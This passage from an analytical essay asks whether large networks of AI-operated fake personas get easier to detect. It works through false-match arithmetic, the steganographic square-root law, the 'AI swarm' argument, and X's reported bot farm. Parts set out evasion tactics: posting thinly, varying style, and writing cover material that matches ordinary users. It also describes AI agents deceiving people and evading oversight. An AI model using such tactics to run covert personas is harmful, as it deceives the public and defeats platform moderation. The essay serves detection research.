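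How far the search spreads depends on how many further personas each discovery leads to. If the average is one half, a search that starts with two personas will end with about four. If the average is two and the links are random, the search will usually reach about 80% of the network. If the personas are split into separate groups, the search will stay within the groups where it started unless the groups share something, such as a server.

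Mistakes spread too. If each step is right 90% of the time, an account three steps from the confirmed pair has only a 73% chance of belonging to the network. A moderator who treats each new suspect as confirmed will soon be investigating innocent accounts linked to the suspects.

### Fifty trillion comparisons

The moderator of a town forum has about half a million pairs of accounts to consider, while an observer of a platform with 10 million accounts has about 50 trillion. Even a test that wrongly matches only one pair in a billion would produce about 50,000 false links on the platform.

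Those false links could easily make the exposed ones hard to find. The 1,000 personas above expose about five real links, so only one match in 10,000 would be correct. A larger network on the same platform would be easier to find, because it would expose more real links while the number of false ones stayed at 50,000. About 1% of the matches would be real with 10,000 personas, and about half with 100,000, though a network of that size would make up 1% of all accounts.

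Clusters could help the observer. If false links fell at random, hardly any account would have two of them, so a group of ten accounts all linked to each other would stand out. But actual false links are less random. On Telegram, they were concentrated among channels that relay the same news agencies, so channels run by different operators also looked like a cluster.

Contact between personas also lets an observer skip most comparisons. If Ruth, Colin and Tess support each other in one forum, an observer can find them by comparing only its 1,000 members with each other. At one false match per billion pairs, the chance of any false link in the forum would be 0.05%, though false matches are probably more common between members of the same forum.

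### Asking less of each persona

The comparison so far assumes that each new persona posts as much as the existing ones. Suppose instead that the campaign's total is fixed at 1,000 posts. Ten personas who write 100 posts each give an observer 450,000 pairs of posts by different personas to compare, while a thousand personas who write one post each give 499,500. If every pair is equally likely to contain a giveaway, the larger network is hardly more exposed than the smaller one.

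However, the larger network provides much less evidence about each pair of personas. The observer can make 10,000 comparisons between any two of the ten personas, but only one between any two of the thousand. Methods that need several matches to link two accounts would therefore have little evidence to use.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis varied the size of their invented Telegram campaigns. When each channel reworded a claim four times a day, the detector that compared words had an AUC of 0.63 for campaigns of five channels, 0.88 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. This supports the view that larger networks are easier to find, but the twenty channels also published four times as much campaign material as the five. The scoring may also have favored larger campaigns, because it used each channel's five strongest ties, and a channel in a campaign of five has only four fellow members.

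Size made no visible difference to the detector that compared meanings, which found all three campaigns perfectly. The once-a-day campaigns that it detected poorly all had ten channels, so nobody knows whether it would have detected 1,000 such channels.

The drawback of spreading a campaign thinly is that a persona that posts once has no reputation and few readers. But as more real people write with the same models, personas will need to do less to blend in, as in the simulated Telegram where one model wrote everyone's messages.

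### The square-root law

Steganography is the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking material such as photographs. Researchers have proved that the amount someone can safely hide this way grows only with the square root of the space available, as Ker (2010) explains in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*.

In the simplest version, an image has n pixels, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A message of size m changes some of them, and a pixel that carries part of the message is 1 with a different probability, q. An observer counts the ones. The message shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while chance alone makes the count vary by about √(np(1 − p)). What matters is the ratio:

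signal / noise = m|q − p| / √(np(1 − p))

In an image of a million pixels, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, chance makes the count vary by about 500. A message of size 1,000 shifts the count by 100, which is hard to notice, but one of size 10,000 shifts it by 1,000, which is fairly easy to notice. In an image 100 times as large, chance variation is ten times as large, so a message ten times as large is equally hard to notice.

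Ker proves that some detector eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate if the message grows faster than √n, and that every detector eventually becomes unreliable if it grows more slowly. Under mild conditions, the same law applies when someone spreads a message over many images and an observer pools the evidence from all of them.

In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested the law on real images with four detection methods and found close agreement. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), Vlasov repeated the work with newer methods and found that the law still held, although √n log n may describe the capacity more precisely.

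The law applies to personas only by analogy, because several of its assumptions fail for them. With accounts in place of images, if three personas could hide in a forum of 1,000 members, 300 could hide on a platform with 10 million, rather than the 30,000 that proportional growth would give. A larger network could therefore hide on the bigger platform, but it would make up a smaller share of the accounts.

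The square-root law applies when hiding something changes the statistics of the material around it. If the hidden version matches ordinary material exactly, nobody can detect it, and the amount that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the space available. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that a sender who can write the covering material, instead of just altering it, can avoid the square-root limit. An operator has this control because they write every word of a persona's posts.

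But perfect imitation requires knowing exactly how ordinary members behave. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers perfect hiding unlikely ever to be achieved in complex media, because neither side knows the source that well. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, a program could tell the model's posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the law as universal, since the answer depends on which hiding methods one considers realistic.

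The simplest proof also assumes that pixels are independent. Later versions allow each pixel to depend on its neighbours, and Ker conjectures that the law holds wherever such influence fades quickly. But influence on a forum can last for years. Members answer one another, react to the same news, and remember what they told Ruth in confidence.

Ker's detector is given the frequency of 1s among untouched pixels, whereas a moderator has only a rough idea of normal behaviour. Each altered pixel also provides the same small amount of evidence, but the evidence in a persona's posts can be much less even. A thousand dull posts may reveal nothing, while one remark about a bakery may be enough to link two personas.

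Finally, the law is about detecting that something is hidden, not locating it. On the platform with 50,000 false links, 10,000 personas would add about 500 real ones. If the false links were independent, chance would make their number vary by only about 220, so a statistician who knew the normal level might suspect that a network was present. But 99% of the matched pairs would still be innocent, so a moderator couldn't tell from the total which accounts to suspend.

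### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI will let networks grow without becoming more conspicuous. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. A swarm could escape detectors that look for similar accounts by giving its personas different slang and posting rhythms, and might eventually learn to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement.

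Schroeder and colleagues base this forecast on what AI agents can do; they did not test a swarm against a detector. They call their claims about harm conditional and describe detection as an arms race in which defenders try to make manipulation more expensive and discovery more likely.

The Telegram experiment supports part of the argument, since rewording and staggering the posts defeated the simplest detectors. But the personas in a campaign still have to promote something, and they can vary that much less than their wording, so comparing the meaning of their posts can reveal it.

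Adaptation may also create evidence that personas are linked. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run millions of small experiments and rapidly spread whatever works, which means passing information between personas. If Ruth's joke about the mayor does well and 40 supposed strangers make similar jokes within the hour, that change links them, even if they had never sounded alike before. Real people also copy popular jokes, so an observer would need to see this happen repeatedly. A swarm of 1,000 that learns from one pool of results would give the observer far more examples than a swarm of ten.

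Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) also look beyond individual accounts in *IO Factory*, which shares three authors with the swarm paper. They argue that the useful signals are how accounts divide up roles, respond to feedback and repeatedly reach the same audience, and that outside researchers often lack the data to see them. Their simulation ran with up to 100,000 agents, but it measured how far a campaign moved simulated opinions, so it does not show whether a network of that size would be easy to find.

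Another reply is that few operators will build such swarms. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, notes that the deceptive use of AI in the 2024 elections was more limited than researchers had expected, and found that legal fears, reputational risks and social context held people back. This evidence concerns how often people will try, not whether they would succeed, and the AI-run networks that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2026 already make it look dated. Those networks were often crude, but careful ones are less likely to appear in a report.

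### X's 200,000 accounts

In the largest recent case, X said on 27 August 2026 that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, which it described as one bot farm. It said 200 of them were trying to influence the American debate about AI data centres and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

Those 200 accounts form 19,900 of the roughly 20 billion pairs in the farm, so an observer who searched for accounts pushing the data centre theme could have linked at most one pair in a million. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not explain what the other accounts were doing, who ran them or how many people they reached.

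X didn't say how it had linked the accounts either. It may have used data that platforms can see and outsiders can't, which DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* says includes network addresses, login patterns and devices. DiResta, who analysed many such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, warns that this data may show where a network operates without showing who runs it. She asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a larger spam operation. A farm might also rent accounts to several customers, so accounts from the same supplier could have different operators.

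One clue can lead an outside researcher to more accounts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University noticed the obscure hashtag "capacityauction" in screenshots that X had published. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he searched an archive of suspended accounts for the hashtag and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had received any engagement.

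The same hashtag appears in OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (June 2026), about the ChatGPT users who posed as American workers and mothers. Linvill considers the two operations clearly connected. The hashtag alone is weaker evidence, because it refers to a real electricity auction that real people discuss. The link also went no further than a shared theme, which gave no way to get from those 59 accounts to the other 199,800.

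Each account had posted only two or three times, too little for most methods that compare public behaviour. X suspended them anyway, probably before they could attract a following. Low activity seems to have offered little protection from X itself, although it would have made the accounts very hard for anyone else to link.

If X's description is right, a platform can find a very large network. The case doesn't show that size made the network easier to find, because X did not reveal how it detected the network or how many smaller farms it had missed. X also has a stake in the subject, since its owner, Elon Musk, runs companies that depend on data centres.

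### What decides the answer

The number of personas matters less than how often they have a chance to reveal one another and who is watching when they do. A simple model is

expected recognised leaks = contacts × leak rate × share recognised

A contact is an occasion when one persona could use what another has learned. The leak rate is the share of contacts on which it does, and the last term is the share of leaks that the observer would recognise. Suppose every pair of personas in a group has 100 contacts, one contact in 1,000 produces a leak, and the observer recognises one leak in 50. The table shows the chance of at least one recognised leak, assuming leaks are independent.

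| Network and observer | Contacts | Expected recognised leaks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten personas | 4,500 | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 personas in separate groups of ten | 450,000 | 9 | 99.99% |
| The same 1,000 personas, leaking a tenth as often | 450,000 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Ten personas, with an observer who recognises every leak | 4,500 | 4.5 | 98.9% |

The operator of the separate groups will almost certainly have a leak somewhere, but any particular group has only an 8.6% chance of exposure. Reducing contact further would lower the risk, but it would also make the network less able to act on what its personas learn. The leak rate depends heavily on the model and memory system. In Zhang's tests, some models almost never used a secret that others repeated most of the time, and that difference could easily matter more than a tenfold change in network size.

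Access to private data can matter as much. If an observer recognises every leak, ten personas are nearly as exposed as the 1,000 in separate groups. A forum reader can only wonder how Colin knew about the bakery, but the platform can confirm that Harold told only Ruth. No single company sees everything, however. DiResta reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them as part of covert networks, including 81 linked to China.

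The time and money needed to check each suspected link limit how many an observer can follow up. If each of the 50,000 false links took 15 minutes to dismiss, one person would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of work. AI could make this much cheaper. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues' agent cost, checking all 50,000 links would cost $50,000 to $200,000. But if only five real links were mixed in with the false ones, the agent would have to wrongly confirm fewer than one false link in 10,000 for most of the links it confirmed to be real. A platform that could check only 500 links would need a test that made at most one false match per 100 billion pairs, and a test that strict would probably miss most of the real links.
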